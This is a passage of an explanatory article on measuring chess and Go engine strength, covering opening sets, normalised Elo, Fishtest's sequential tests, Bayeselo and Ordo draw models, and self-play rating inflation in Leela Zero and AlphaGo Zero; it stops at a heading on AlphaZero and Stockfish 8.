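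Pohl measured the effect directly in *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024* by having Stockfish 16 play Torch 1 from several opening sets, at three minutes a side plus one second a move. He took the unbalanced sets from human games between players rated at least 2200, and sorted them by the engine KomodoDragon's evaluation of White's advantage after six or eight moves, in units of roughly a pawn. Each row below is a match of 1,000 games. The last column applies the formula above to each result, treating the games as independent.

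| Opening set | Stockfish's wins | Draws | Losses | Gap in Elo | Games needed to exclude zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (SF_8moves_v3) | 64 | 916 | 20 | 15 | 160 |
| Balanced (Feobos) | 78 | 911 | 11 | 24 | 70 |
| White ahead by 0.85–0.94, six moves | 335 | 569 | 96 | 85 | 25 |
| White ahead by 0.95–1.04, eight moves | 415 | 426 | 159 | 92 | 30 |
| White ahead by 1.05–1.14, eight moves | 430 | 329 | 241 | 67 | 70 |

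The measured gap between the same two programs at the same speed ranges from 15 to 92 Elo, depending on the openings. Each figure has a margin of error, so the step from 85 to 92 may be noise, but the jump from 15 to 85 is too large to be. Unbalanced openings scatter the results more, but they widen the gap by a larger factor, so it takes fewer games to tell which program is stronger. Scoring those games in pairs would further reduce the number needed in the unbalanced rows.

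Too much imbalance reduces the benefit, as the last row suggests. An opening separates engines best when it lies close to the border between a draw and a win, where a slightly better defender draws and a slightly worse one loses. Once an opening is clearly winning for White, both engines win with White and the pair ends 1–1. Pohl recommends choosing a set that gives between 45% and 60% draws and switching to a milder one if the draw rate falls below 45%. In his January 2026 list, White won 49.7% of the games and Black 0.8%. Because Black so rarely wins, nearly every won pair ends 1.5–0.5.

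In August 2021, Stockfish's developers switched to unbalanced openings on Fishtest, the system on which volunteers' computers play the games that decide whether a change to the engine is accepted. Pohl (2021) reported in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework* that they adopted a set of his openings and expected draws to fall from around 90% to around 50%. One risk, according to the proposal he quoted, was that the new openings would slightly favour changes that help in sharp positions, with effects nobody could predict. The developers planned to compare the old and new sets again after a few months.

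The choice of openings therefore changes how much progress an engine is reported to have made. In *Stockfish 15.1 is ready* (2022), the forum user Vinvin posted Fishtest figures for matches between Stockfish 15.1 and its predecessor, Stockfish 15. The engines played 60,000 games with each set of starting positions, using one processor thread and one minute per side plus 0.6 seconds per move.

| Starting positions | Gain of Stockfish 15.1 over Stockfish 15 |
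|---|---|
| Standard chess, balanced openings | 7.46 |
| Standard chess, unbalanced openings | 17.04 |
| Fischer Random | 29.45 |
| Double Fischer Random | 53.51 |

The release notes for Stockfish 15.1 report a gain of up to 50 Elo in Double Fischer Random. In standard chess, according to the same notes, the new version wins twice as many game pairs as it loses. In the release notes for Stockfish 19, the Stockfish team claims a gain of up to 44 Elo over Stockfish 18 and more than three game pairs won for each one lost. Pohl (2026), in *VLTC Stockfish testing (vs. latest Stockfish release)*, measured a gain of 30 Elo, with a margin of 8, from 3,000 games at 30 minutes a side. The figures of 44 and 30 can both be correct, because "up to" refers to the most favourable test and Pohl's games were slow, with about 65% draws even from unbalanced openings.

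Mixing balanced and unbalanced openings on one list causes a subtler problem, which Larry Kaufman of the Komodo team described in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* (2021). If only some testers in a group use unbalanced openings, an engine's lead depends largely on how many of its games came from each kind, and a new top engine would get a much higher rating if more of its games happened to start from unbalanced positions. Kaufman thought unbalanced openings do no harm when the whole group uses them.

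### Measuring the gap against the spread

Since the openings change both the gap and the scatter of the results, it helps to have a measure that combines them. Fishtest uses normalised Elo, which divides the lead in score by the spread:

normalised Elo = 347.4 × (score − 0.5) / standard deviation per game

For paired games, the standard deviation per game is √2 times the standard deviation of the halved pair scores. The constant 347.4 makes ordinary and normalised Elo agree for two nearly equal engines that never draw. In the match Jouni posted, the score was 0.5605 and the standard deviation per game was 0.2047, so the gap of 42.2 ordinary Elo equals 102.7 normalised Elo. In the Season 28 superfinal, Stockfish's 53 ordinary Elo equals about 110 normalised Elo.

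For small gaps, the error margin of normalised Elo depends only on the number of games. The standard error of a score is its standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of games. Normalised Elo is already divided by the standard deviation, so the standard deviation cancels out and the 95% margin is 681 / √games. After 30,000 games the margin is ±3.9, whatever the draw rate. Stockfish's developers say they use normalised Elo because this makes the length of a test predictable.

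Normalised Elo still depends on the openings. Stockfish's lead over Torch is about 53 with the first balanced set in Pohl's table and at least 136 with the mildest unbalanced one. But normalised Elo gives testers a fair way to compare opening sets, because the set that produces the larger normalised gap between the same engines needs fewer games to tell them apart. The developers who switched Fishtest to unbalanced openings proposed to judge the old and new sets by this gap.

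### The sequential test on Fishtest

Most changes to Stockfish are worth an Elo or two at best, and many are worth nothing. Fishtest evaluates them with a sequential probability ratio test, which checks the results as games are played and stops once there is enough evidence to accept or reject the change. Fixing the number of games in advance would waste most of them on changes that could have been accepted or rejected early.

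The test compares two hypotheses about the true gain from a patch (a proposed change to the engine). At long time controls, these are usually gains of 0.5 and 2.5 normalised Elo. The software calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be if the gain were 2.5 than if it were 0.5, and takes the natural logarithm of that ratio. The patch passes if the logarithm reaches +2.94 and fails if it falls to −2.94. The limit of 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 0.95 / 0.05, which sets the chance of a wrong verdict at 5% when the true gain is exactly one of the two values. The developers use a generalised form of the test because they don't know in advance how often the engines will draw or split a pair of games, and must estimate that from the same games.

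A log of accepted changes in the forum thread *Stockfish* includes a test from spring 2025 that passed after 111,706 games at a very long time control. The new version won 29,050, lost 28,619 and drew 54,037. In pairs, from worst to best, the five counts were 13, 10,218, 34,959, 10,651 and 12. The gain is 1.34 ordinary Elo, or 3.09 normalised Elo with a standard error of 1.04. For results this close to even, the logarithm of the ratio comes to

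(2.5 − 0.5) × (3.09 − 1.5) / 1.04² = 2.95

where 1.5 is the midpoint between the two hypotheses. That is just over the bound, so the test stopped and the patch went in.

This test was not unusually long. Pollock, in *Ptnml(0-2)*, quotes another test with the same bounds that passed after 184,664 games, with a gain of 1.11 Elo. In theory, such a test lasts about 160,000 games on average if the true gain equals the value in either hypothesis, and about 260,000 if it lies halfway between them, where the results favor neither. A patch with a large effect passes or fails much sooner. To save computing time, a patch normally has to pass a similar test in short games before the long one begins, as Stockfish's *Creating my first test* explains.

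Passing the long test is good evidence that a patch is not useless, but it doesn't establish that the gain is as large as the upper bound. With bounds of 0.5 and 2.5, a patch that does nothing passes about 1% of the time, one worth 1.5 passes half the time and one worth 2.5 passes 95% of the time. In the 111,706-game test, those bounds were only about 0.2 and 1.1 in ordinary Elo. The measured gain also tends to be too high, because the test stops when the results look good. Fishtest has a separate formula for estimating the gain after a sequential test.

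The bounds differ when a programmer removes code to make the engine simpler. Daniel Monroe's patch of April 2025, which dropped one of the tables that Stockfish uses to decide which moves to examine first, was tested with bounds of −1.75 and 0.25 and passed after 70,208 games. For these patches the developers only want assurance that the simpler engine isn't appreciably weaker, and a patch that weakens it by a fraction of an Elo has a fair chance of passing.

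Small losses could add up over many such patches, so the developers also play long matches between the current version and an older release. The interim result that Jouni posted came from one of these matches. The developers also use a chi-squared test to find volunteers' computers whose results differ from the norm by too much to be chance.

Programmers of other engines use the same method. The guide *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* recommends OpenBench, a framework that spreads the games over many computers, and names two simpler tools for a single machine.

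### The best of ten openings

Fishtest compares two versions at a time. Ranking many candidates at once by score is more likely to mislead. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, using chess openings instead of engines. They had Stockfish 15.1 play itself at three artificially weakened settings, with only 10 milliseconds a move. At each setting, it played 290 games with each of ten first moves for White.

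White won most often with 1.e4 at the weakest setting, 1.d4 at the middle one and 1.Nf3 at the strongest, but the statistical tests gave no good evidence that the best first move depends on playing strength. At each setting, the gap between the best and worst first moves was between 12 and 14 percentage points. In simulations where all ten moves were equally good, the gap was typically about 9 points and reached about 13 points 5% of the time.

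Flick and colleagues then simulated ten openings whose true win rates differed, with a mean of 45% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. After 290 games per opening, the best opening ranked first in only about 44% of the simulations, but it was among the top three in 78%, so a few hundred games are enough for a shortlist. For the best opening to rank first in 80% of the simulations, each opening needed about 5,000 games, or about 10,000 if the standard deviation was 2 points. These figures depend on the assumed standard deviation. For the real openings it was probably 3 points or less, which makes a ranking based on 290 games even less reliable.

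Extreme results also tend to shrink when retested. In one test of ten opening moves, White won 40.0% of its games with 1.d3 and 46.9% with the other nine. The deficit was statistically significant even after a correction for picking the worst of ten. The researchers then fixed the hypothesis and played 2,700 new games, in which 1.d3 won 37.4% and the others 40.0%, a difference that chance could easily produce. However, the new games don't rule out a deficit as large as the first.

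In another experiment they picked the best-scoring replies for Black from a survey of nearly 7,000 games and compared them in new games with Stockfish 19's own choices. The picked replies scored 3 to 4 points fewer per hundred games, although the margins of error included zero. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours candidates that were lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to new games.

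The method detects differences that are large enough. Flick and colleagues ran the same analysis on Connect Four, a solved game in which the first player can force a win only by starting in the centre column. In 290 games per column between two weak programs, starting in the centre won 63.1% of the time, 22.5 percentage points more than the average for the other columns. The differences between the leading chess engines are far smaller.

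The same bias can affect a list that singles out its best engine. In November 2026 Pohl's best Stockfish was a development version from late October, nine Elo ahead of Stockfish 19 after 3,000 games played over five days, with a margin of ±8. A development version twelve days older was three Elo ahead of Stockfish 19. Pohl's margins ignore the pairing of games and are probably too wide. But he named the higher-rated of two similar versions as the best, so its lead of nine is more likely to be too large than too small.

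## Why do different rating programs give different amounts of progress?

The CCRL and CEGT lists differ by almost 200 points on how much the best engine improved from 2006 to October 2021. The top rating rose by 585 points on CCRL's 40/15 list and by 778 on CEGT's 40/20 list. These figures come from rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year*, which gives the top single-processor engine on each list for every year. The table shows selected years.

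| Year | Best engine, CCRL | Rating | Best engine, CEGT | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Rybka 2.2 | 2921 | Rybka 2.1 | 2807 |
| 2008 | Rybka 3 | 3051 | Rybka 3 | 2920 |
| 2012 | Houdini 3 | 3162 | Houdini 3 | 3071 |
| 2014 | Komodo 8 | 3207 | Komodo 8 | 3147 |
| 2016 | Stockfish 8 | 3301 | Stockfish 8 | 3313 |
| 2020 | ShashChess 15.0 | 3479 | Stockfish 12 | 3530 |
| 2021 | Stockfish 14 | 3506 | Stockfish 14 | 3585 |

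The two groups play different games, on different computers and against different opponents. In some years different engines also led the two lists, but that doesn't explain the discrepancy, because comparing the same two engines makes it larger. Rybka 3 and Stockfish 14 each topped both lists, and the gap between them is 455 points at CCRL and 665 at CEGT. CEGT's gain is also larger on every step in this table between engines that led both lists.

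The groups also calculate their ratings with different software: CCRL uses Bayeselo and CEGT uses Ordo. Bayeselo counts draws double, according to a hint from Larry Kaufman reported on rebel13.nl.

### What a draw is worth

Ordo uses only the points scored, so two draws have the same effect as a win and a loss. An engine that scores 76% against another is rated about 200 rating points higher, whether it won 76 games and lost 24 or won 52 and drew 48.

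Bayeselo looks for the ratings under which the recorded wins, draws and losses would have been most probable. An expected score is not enough for that. The program needs a probability for each outcome, and it gets them from its draw model, which has a parameter called drawElo:

win = 1 / (1 + 10^((drawElo − D)/400))

loss = 1 / (1 + 10^((drawElo + D)/400))

draw = 1 − win − loss

D is the rating lead, as before. Bayeselo also adds about 33 points to D for the engine playing White. The sums below omit this adjustment because the engines swap colours.

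Multiplying out the fractions gives another expression for the draw:

draw = c × win × loss, where c = 10^(drawElo/200) − 1

Because the factor c is the same for every rating gap, a draw has the same effect on the fitted ratings as one win plus one loss. This is what Kaufman meant by draws counting double. In Bayeselo, 52 wins and 48 draws are the same evidence about D as 100 wins and 48 losses.

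This does no harm as long as drawElo matches the real frequency of draws. If it doesn't, the gaps come out too small or too large. For two engines close in strength, solving the fit gives a simple rule:

gap in Bayeselo / gap in ordinary Elo = (1 + assumed draw rate) / (1 + actual draw rate)

The rule includes a rescaling that Bayeselo applies by default so that its curve has the same slope as the ordinary Elo curve at D = 0. If the assumed and actual draw rates agree, the ratio is 1 and the two programs give the same gap. If engines draw more often than drawElo implies, Bayeselo gives a smaller gap.

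Kaufman (2021), in *BayesianElo or Ordo ?*, asked what would happen to the 76% score if nearly half the games were draws. The forum user Ferdy tested this in Bayeselo with 48% draws and no losses, and got a gap of 158 points after 1,000 games and 160 after 10,000. More games made the estimate more precise but did not bring it back to 200. Assuming that the programs agree when there are no draws, Kaufman concluded that the same score could mean anything from 160 to 200 points. Bayeselo's formula gives a wider range, since 76 wins and 24 losses come out at about 240 with the default drawElo.

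Bayeselo also pulls ratings together by starting from a prior, an assumption that players are close in strength. This effect fades with more games. In one of Coulom's examples, one win puts the winner 82 points ahead, and ten wins out of ten put it 338 ahead. For an engine with thousands of games, the effect is negligible.

### Draws in 2005 and draws now

For two equal engines, D is zero and the draw rate depends on drawElo alone.

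| drawElo | Draws between equal engines |
|---|---|
| 97.3 (the default) | 27% |
| 120 | 33% |
| 192 | 50% |
| 338 | 75% |
| 512 | 90% |

Coulom estimated the default from 29,610 games of a tournament series called WBEC. Engines then were much weaker and drew much less. On CCRL's Blitz list of May 2026, the twelve highest-rated engines drew between 75% and 90% of their games. Draw rates are lower at very fast time controls and with sharper openings, but still far above 27%. Schröder counted 63.7% draws in one set of 30,000 fast games among leading engines.

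By the rule above, the default setting gives 73% of the ordinary Elo gap between two engines that draw 75% of their games, and 67% if they draw 90%. Kaufman later guessed that the gaps among top engines might shrink by a factor approaching two, but with the default the factor can't exceed about 1.6, even if almost every game is a draw.

Testers had noticed the compression long before. Laskos (2012), in *Ordo vs. Bayeselo*, complained that he did not know what a Bayeselo point meant, because the ratings did not convert to scores by the usual formula. In the same thread, Adam Hair described how he had rated three collections of games with each program, plotted White's actual score against the rating gap and fitted a curve. Ordo's ratings agreed well with its own model once he allowed for White's advantage. Bayeselo's default ratings were too close together, which Hair blamed mainly on the rescaling.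 When he switched the rescaling off and estimated drawElo and White's advantage from the games, the ratings matched Bayeselo's model very well.

Another user, Michel, called the criticism "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). He had plotted the curves for a drawElo of 200 and found that, after rescaling, Bayeselo's expected scores were almost the same as ordinary Elo's unless the rating gap was very large. His plots are correct, but they show only that the draw model causes little distortion when its parameter suits the games. Hair had shown what happens with the default value.

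### Kaufman's complaint and CCRL's answer

In April 2023, Kaufman asked CCRL's testers whether they still used the default value. He argued that it dated from when engines were much weaker and flattened the top of their list. He wrote that this might be part of the reason CCRL seemed to show no progress while CEGT did.

Graham Banks confirmed that CCRL used the defaults. The testers had tried other values more than ten years earlier, including a drawElo of 117.9 from their blitz games, but nobody remembered how they had derived it. Banks also pointed out that Stockfish's gains showed up readily on the Fischer Random list. Another tester was willing to use better values if any existed, but said each of the three lists would need its own, and he doubted that the experts would agree on them. Gabor Szots, also of CCRL, said the testers could not understand the paper that explains the method.

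Kaufman proposed a shortcut. Take only games between engines within about 25 points of each other, count the draws and convert the result with the formula. For equal engines with draw rate d, it becomes

drawElo = 400 × log10((1 + d) / (1 − d))

He estimated that equal opponents on the blitz list draw 40% of their games or slightly more, and guessed a drawElo of 150 to 160. A 40% draw rate converts to a drawElo of 147, and 42% converts to 156.

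Nothing changed that year, but the testers returned to the question in January 2024. In *CCRL question re bayeselo*, Modern Times (2024) reported running the complete 40/15 database through Ordo, which estimated that equal opponents draw 49.6% of their games. Szots then used an option Bayeselo had always had to estimate the parameter from the same database, and got a drawElo of 194, equivalent to a draw rate of 50.7%. The two programs use different models, but their estimates were only about one percentage point apart, and both were far above the default's 27%. The option also removed the need for experts to agree on a value, and Modern Times wondered why it wasn't the default.

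Within about a week, CCRL had recalculated all its lists, estimating drawElo and White's advantage from each list's own games. It reported that the rating spread from bottom to top was now similar to Ordo's.

Vanthoor (2024), in *CCRL rating list*, asked why many engines in the lower half of the blitz list had suddenly lost about 120 points. He had expected his own engine to be rated about 2170, but it would now be at about 2050, while Stockfish seemed to have gained something like 50 points. No engine had played any better or worse. Kaufman estimated from these figures that ratings had spread out from a point around 3000 by somewhat over 10%. This is consistent with the rule, under which raising the assumed draw rate from 27% to between 40% and 42% stretches small rating gaps by 10 to 12%.

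### One parameter for the whole list

The new setting fits the average game in the pool, but few games are close to that average. On CCRL's Blitz list of May 2026, engines rated around 2500 draw roughly a quarter of their games, while those at the top draw 75% or more. Michel objected in 2024 that Bayeselo's predicted draw rate depends only on the rating gap between two engines, not on how strong they both are. The table applies this rule to small gaps at different levels.

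| Actual draw rate | Share of the Elo gap shown, default (27%) | Share shown, drawElo 194 (51%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 106% | 126% |
| 50% | 85% | 100% |
| 75% | 73% | 86% |
| 90% | 67% | 79% |

The 2024 change made the middle of the list agree with ordinary Elo. It moved the bottom further from ordinary Elo, where the gaps are now too wide, and left the top compressed, though less than before. Kaufman had predicted this. He thought Ordo was better for getting the whole range right, but that Bayeselo with a fairly high drawElo was acceptable for anyone who cares mostly about the top.

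Michel suggested letting drawElo increase linearly with the average rating of the two opponents, which would need two parameters instead of one. In an older forum thread, *Advantage for White; Bayeselo (to Rémi Coulom)*, a poster called Edmund described a similar model built from CCRL's games and found that it predicted results only 0.15 percentage points better on average.

Not all of CCRL's testers have accepted the word "compression". One wrote in 2021 that he would instead say that Ordo expands the ratings. He has a point about the unit, since any list could multiply all its gaps by 1.2 and keep the same order. But readers use the ordinary Elo formula to convert rating gaps into scores, and Ordo's gaps are the right size for that.

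### How much of the 193 points is the model?

CCRL's change of setting lets us estimate this effect. Raising the assumed draw rate from 27% to 51% stretches small rating gaps by about 18%. Applying that to the full 2006–2021 period would turn CCRL's gain of 585 points into about 690, so this one parameter would account for more than half of the difference from CEGT's gain of 778.

From Rybka 3 to Stockfish 14, the same correction raises CCRL's gain from 455 points to about 540, still 125 short of CEGT's 665. The compression that remains at the top could explain some or most of the rest. If 75% of the games linking the two engines had been draws, the default would have turned 665 points into about 485, close to CCRL's published 455. But engines drew less in 2008 than in 2021, so 75% is probably too high for the whole period. The draw model probably explains about half the discrepancy or more,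 and the different games, opponents and hardware explain the remainder.

According to a 2021 comment by one of its testers, CCRL also once lowered its whole list by 100 points because the testers felt the ratings were too high. This can't have reduced the gain if all the yearly figures come from the same edition of the list, because every engine would have lost the same 100 points.

The years since 2021 don't offer a better comparison. In February 2026 Schüle gave Stockfish 18 on one processor a rating of 3612 on CEGT's main list, only 27 points above Stockfish 14's rating of October 2021. CCRL's 40/15 rating for Stockfish in November 2026 was about 3650, with no version or processor count given, which is 144 points above Stockfish 14's old rating. The order of the two lists has reversed, but if the 40/15 list moved as the blitz list did, about 50 of CCRL's points come from the new setting.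 CEGT's small gain shows that using Ordo doesn't guarantee large gains. When nearly all games end in draws, scores hardly change, and Ordo calculates ratings only from scores.

### Checking a list for compression

The quickest check is to convert an engine's score to a rating gap with the Elo formula and compare that with the average gap to its opponents, which CCRL prints beside each rating along with the score. On the Blitz list of May 2026, second-placed Torch scored 59.2%, which converts to a gap of 65 points, while its opponents averaged 56 points below it. The listed gap is 87% of the Elo gap. For Stockfish it is 88%, and both are close to what the table above gives for an estimated drawElo at that level.

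On the Chess324 list that Banks posted in September 2026, Stockfish 18 scored 63.4%, which implies a 95-point advantage, but its opponents were rated only 72 points below it on average. That gap is about a quarter smaller than the score implies, and the same is true for PlentyChess and Reckless. The list contains only strong engines, so a drawElo estimated from its own games should have left almost no compression. The old default would produce a shortfall of this size if about 70% of the games were draws. The list may therefore still use the default, in which case its gaps are about a quarter too small, unlike those on CCRL's main lists.

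This check works only when the opponents are fairly close in strength. On the Double Fischer Random list in the same post, Stockfish 17.1 scored 68.6%, which corresponds to a 136-point lead, against opponents rated 157 points below it on average. That difference doesn't by itself show that the list stretches gaps, because its engines are spread over more than 500 points. Expected score rises more slowly as the rating gap grows, so a score against such a wide field converts to a smaller lead than the average gap.

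A more thorough check is to download the games, sort them by rating gap and calculate the stronger engine's score at each gap. Edmund did this with CCRL's full game file, which at the time had default Bayeselo ratings. H. G. Muller saw in the resulting graph that real scores rose more steeply with the gap than the ratings predicted. At a gap of around 200 points, real and predicted scores differed by as much as five percentage points, and he suggested stretching the ratings by 15 to 20%. A 20% stretch raises the Elo formula's predicted score at a 200-point gap from 76% to 80%.

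Coulom replied that ratings should be tested on games that weren't used to compute them, because a model can match the average results and still predict individual games badly. Muller accepted the principle but thought it hardly matters with so many games. He is probably right about compression, since reusing the games makes the test more lenient and so can't explain a mismatch of five points.

Neither check separates the effect of the draw model from the other differences between two lists. That requires running both programs on the same file of games, as CCRL's testers did in 2024. Any reader can do this, because CCRL publishes its games and both programs are free.

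## Why do ratings from self-play come out too high?

Even with a perfect draw model, a rating program depends on the games it receives. Many well-known ratings in computer chess and Go come from self-play, in which versions or copies of the same program play each other. Developers like self-play because a suitable opponent is always available and because games between near equals are the most informative. But self-play tends to show larger rating gains than games against unrelated opponents, which is known as self-play inflation.

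### One ply deeper

Ken Thompson made the first self-play experiments of this kind with his chess machine Belle in the early 1980s. He had copies of Belle play each other, with one copy searching one ply (a move by one side) further ahead than its opponent. In 1982 each extra ply was worth an average of 246 Elo. Other programmers repeated the experiment, and Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, collected their results:

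| Year | Program | Games per match | Average gain per extra ply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 20 | 246 |
| 1983 | Belle | 20 | 217 |
| 1990 | Hitech | 16 | 195 |
| 1990 | Lotech | 16 | 232 |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 20 | 228 |
| 1997 | The Turk | 80 | 200 |

These matches were very short. If the deeper copy scores 75% over 20 games without draws, the 95% range runs from 56% to 94%, which corresponds to a rating advantage of about 40 to 480 Elo. Heinz concluded that none of the experiments had measured the gaps with any confidence, and that a match needs at least 1,000 games.

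Heinz then ran seven matches of 1,050 to 3,000 games each between copies of Fritz 6, a commercial engine. The copy searching 6 plies led the 5-ply copy by 159 Elo, but the 12-ply copy led the 11-ply copy by only 84. Over the same range, draws rose from 31% to 52% of the games. More draws shrink an Elo gap, which explains part of the decline, but the lead still falls from 209 to 128 in normalised Elo, which allows for the spread of results. Haworth later recalculated the confidence levels and found that they appeared to be better than Heinz had suggested.

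Heinz's seven gaps add up to 880 Elo, but this total measures only how Fritz performs against itself. He acknowledged that the size of self-play rating differences was an unresolved question, and more games between copies can't answer it.

### What near-copies have in common

The deeper copy of Fritz evaluates positions in the same way as its opponent. Its search covers nearly everything the other copy's does and a little more, so when the two disagree about a move, the deeper one is usually right. An unrelated engine evaluates positions differently, so some of its disagreements with Fritz will concern things that an extra ply doesn't reveal, and there the deeper search helps less.

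The same applies to improvements in an engine's knowledge. Suppose a programmer teaches an engine to recognise a certain kind of attack on the king. The old version doesn't see these attacks coming and repeatedly loses to them. Another opponent may see them coming, in which case the new version gains less against it, as a user called Evert explained in *Issue with self play testing*.

Arpad Elo's model gives a rough estimate of this effect. It assumes that a player's performance varies from game to game around an average, with a standard deviation of 200 points, and that the better performance wins. If one engine's average is 50 points above its opponent's and the two performances vary independently, the standard deviation of the difference between them is 200 × √2, or about 283 points. The stronger engine then wins 57% of the games, which the Elo formula converts back to a gap of about 50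 points.

Near-copies misjudge the same kinds of position, so their performances tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.75, the standard deviation of the difference halves to 141. The same 50-point lead now wins 64% of the games, which converts to nearly 100 Elo. The engine has improved by the same amount as before, but less noise hides the improvement. Self-play is an efficient test for the same reason, since doubling the measured gap lets a tester detect it with only about a quarter as many games.

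### Adding up the steps

Self-play ratings become much less realistic when developers add up many small gains. Suppose a developer releases twenty new versions and each scores 60% against the one before. That score corresponds to a gap of about 70 Elo, so the twenty steps add up to about 1,400. The Elo formula then predicts that the last version will score over 99.9% against the original. If it actually scores 95%, the gap is only about 510 Elo.

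Random errors in the twenty matches couldn't explain a shortfall of nearly 900 points. If each match had 400 games and no draws, the standard error of each match's result would be about 18 Elo. Errors in both directions partly cancel, so the standard error of their sum would be about 79 Elo.

Shared habits can explain these figures. Each version resembles its immediate predecessor, but the last may have little in common with the first. The model above reproduces the figures almost exactly if the performances of neighbouring versions have a correlation of 0.9 and those of the first and last versions have none. Each step then looks large because the two versions are so similar, while the difference in the direct match looks small because the first and last versions have so little in common.

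The Elo formula assumes that rating gaps are additive, but versions of one engine can violate this even when each new version is stronger than all the earlier ones.

### Lucky winners

Developers usually keep a new version only if it beats the current best in a test. The winners are partly lucky, so their ratings come out too high.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely from self-play, used such a test. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that training produced a new neural network every 1,000 steps. Each new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them. The researchers set the threshold above 50% to avoid selecting networks on noise alone.

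The volunteers behind Leela Zero, an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, used a similar test. In *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, the forum user jlt calculated that a network exactly as strong as the current best has about one chance in 39 of scoring at least 55% over 400 games. A network that did so would replace the current best and gain about 35 rating points without being any stronger. The table extends this calculation to networks that are stronger, using the normal approximation and assuming no draws.

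| True gain in Elo | Chance of passing | Average measured gain of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 41 |
| 10 | 8% | 42 |
| 20 | 21% | 44 |
| 35 | 52% | 48 |
| 50 | 82% | 56 |

The test rejects most networks that are no stronger than the current best, but any network that passes must have measured at least 35 points better, whatever its true gain. Weaker candidates need more luck to pass, so their gains are exaggerated the most. If the volunteers tested a hundred networks no stronger than the current best, two or three would pass and together add about 100 points to the scale.

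Unlucky results don't cancel out lucky ones, because a network that is 20 points better but scores only 52% fails the test and never enters the chain of ratings. Nearly all the errors in the ratings of networks that pass are upward, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of promotions.

### Leela Zero passes 12,000

Random play was rated zero on Leela Zero's scale, and each promoted network's rating came from its match against the previous one. By August 2018 the latest network was rated 12,236, while DeepMind rated AlphaGo Master, one of its strongest programs, at 4,858. The two ratings come from different pools of players, so they don't show that Leela Zero was stronger.

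The volunteers also played some of their networks against ELF, a Go program from Facebook whose network stayed the same throughout. The user Uberdude collected the results in chut's thread:

| Date in 2018 | Leela Zero network | Rating on its own scale | ELF's score against it | ELF's lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | about 130 | 10,730 | 93% | 468 |
| 20 May | 141 | 11,185 | 90% | 375 |
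| 29 July | 157 | 11,806 | 72.5% | 168 |
| 30 July | 159 | 11,844 | 79.5% | 236 |
| 25 August | 172 | 12,236 | 69.7% | 146 |

Between May and late August, Leela Zero gained 1,506 points on its own scale, but the lead over it held by ELF, an outside opponent, shrank by only 322 points, about a fifth as much. Uberdude had found the same proportion up to 30 July (232 points out of 1,114) and concluded that the scale was inflated by a factor of about 5.

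The ratings and the results against ELF disagree more in the later rows. Network 159 was rated 38 points higher than network 157 but did 68 points worse against ELF. Network 172 was rated 430 points higher than network 157 but did only 22 points better against ELF, a difference that could easily be chance even if each match had 400 games.

The volunteers placed ELF on Leela Zero's scale by adding its Elo lead over the Leela Zero network it had just played to that network's rating. ELF's rating therefore rose along with Leela Zero's, by 882 points between 4 May and 30 July. Another user, Vargo, pointed out that by the Elo formula the July ELF should have beaten the May ELF in more than 99% of their games, although they were the same network.

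The users disagreed about the cause. One of them, moha, mostly blamed the luck of promoted networks. Bill Spight thought the networks had kept improving at certain shared strengths while still having weaknesses that ELF could exploit.

From network 130 to network 172, about 42 promotions each added an average of 36 points to Leela Zero's scale and about 8 points of strength against ELF. By the calculation above, networks that were truly 10 points better would gain 42 points on average. Luck could therefore have produced all of the inflation, although this doesn't rule out shared weaknesses. The calculation is rough because not every promotion followed the same pattern. For example, the first of the larger networks that Leela Zero adopted in July had a lower rating than its predecessor.

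A fresh match between networks 130 and 172 would help distinguish the two explanations. If luck were the only cause, the newer network should lead by roughly 320 points, its lead when measured through ELF. A much larger lead would suggest that the networks share weaknesses that they don't exploit in each other.

### AlphaGo Zero's 5185

DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero in a tournament with earlier versions of AlphaGo, at five seconds a move, and fitted the ratings with Bayeselo:

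| Program | Rating | What it had done |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | 5,185 | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | beat Fan Hui, the European champion |

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues fixed the ratings of AlphaGo Fan and three older Go programs at values from earlier work, and included the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when fitting the other ratings. They explain in their Methods section that without these games AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

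The games against humans can help only if the two men's ratings came from outside the tournament. Lee Sedol played only AlphaGo Lee in this pool, so if his rating were free to move, the rating program could fit the 4–1 result by adjusting his rating alone. If his rating is fixed, the result does constrain AlphaGo Lee's rating, but five games constrain it only weakly. A 4–1 score is compatible with AlphaGo Lee being anywhere from slightly weaker than Lee Sedol to more than 500 points stronger.

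The human games also can do little to correct ratings above AlphaGo Lee's. AlphaGo Lee is rated 1,446 points below AlphaGo Zero, and that gap comes from games between DeepMind's own programs. AlphaGo Master used the same network architecture and search method as AlphaGo Zero, though its training began with human games. AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over Master converts to a lead of 363 Elo, close to the 327 in the tournament ratings, but neither figure shows how AlphaGo Zero would have done against an equally strong program from another laboratory.

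DeepMind also tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings to perform well in self-play, which could have favoured settings that work best against a similar opponent. The public announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), charts the ratings but doesn't mention self-play bias.

David Silver had given a similar warning about handicap stones, which are extra stones on the board at the start of a game, in May 2017. Okun reported from a summit in Wuzhen, China, that AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three stones, and that Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. Silver cautioned that these margins didn't necessarily convert into handicaps against humans. Professional players suggested this might be because AlphaGo tends to play slowly when ahead, so a version that starts with three extra stones gives its opponent many chances to catch up.

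### AlphaZero and Stockfish 8

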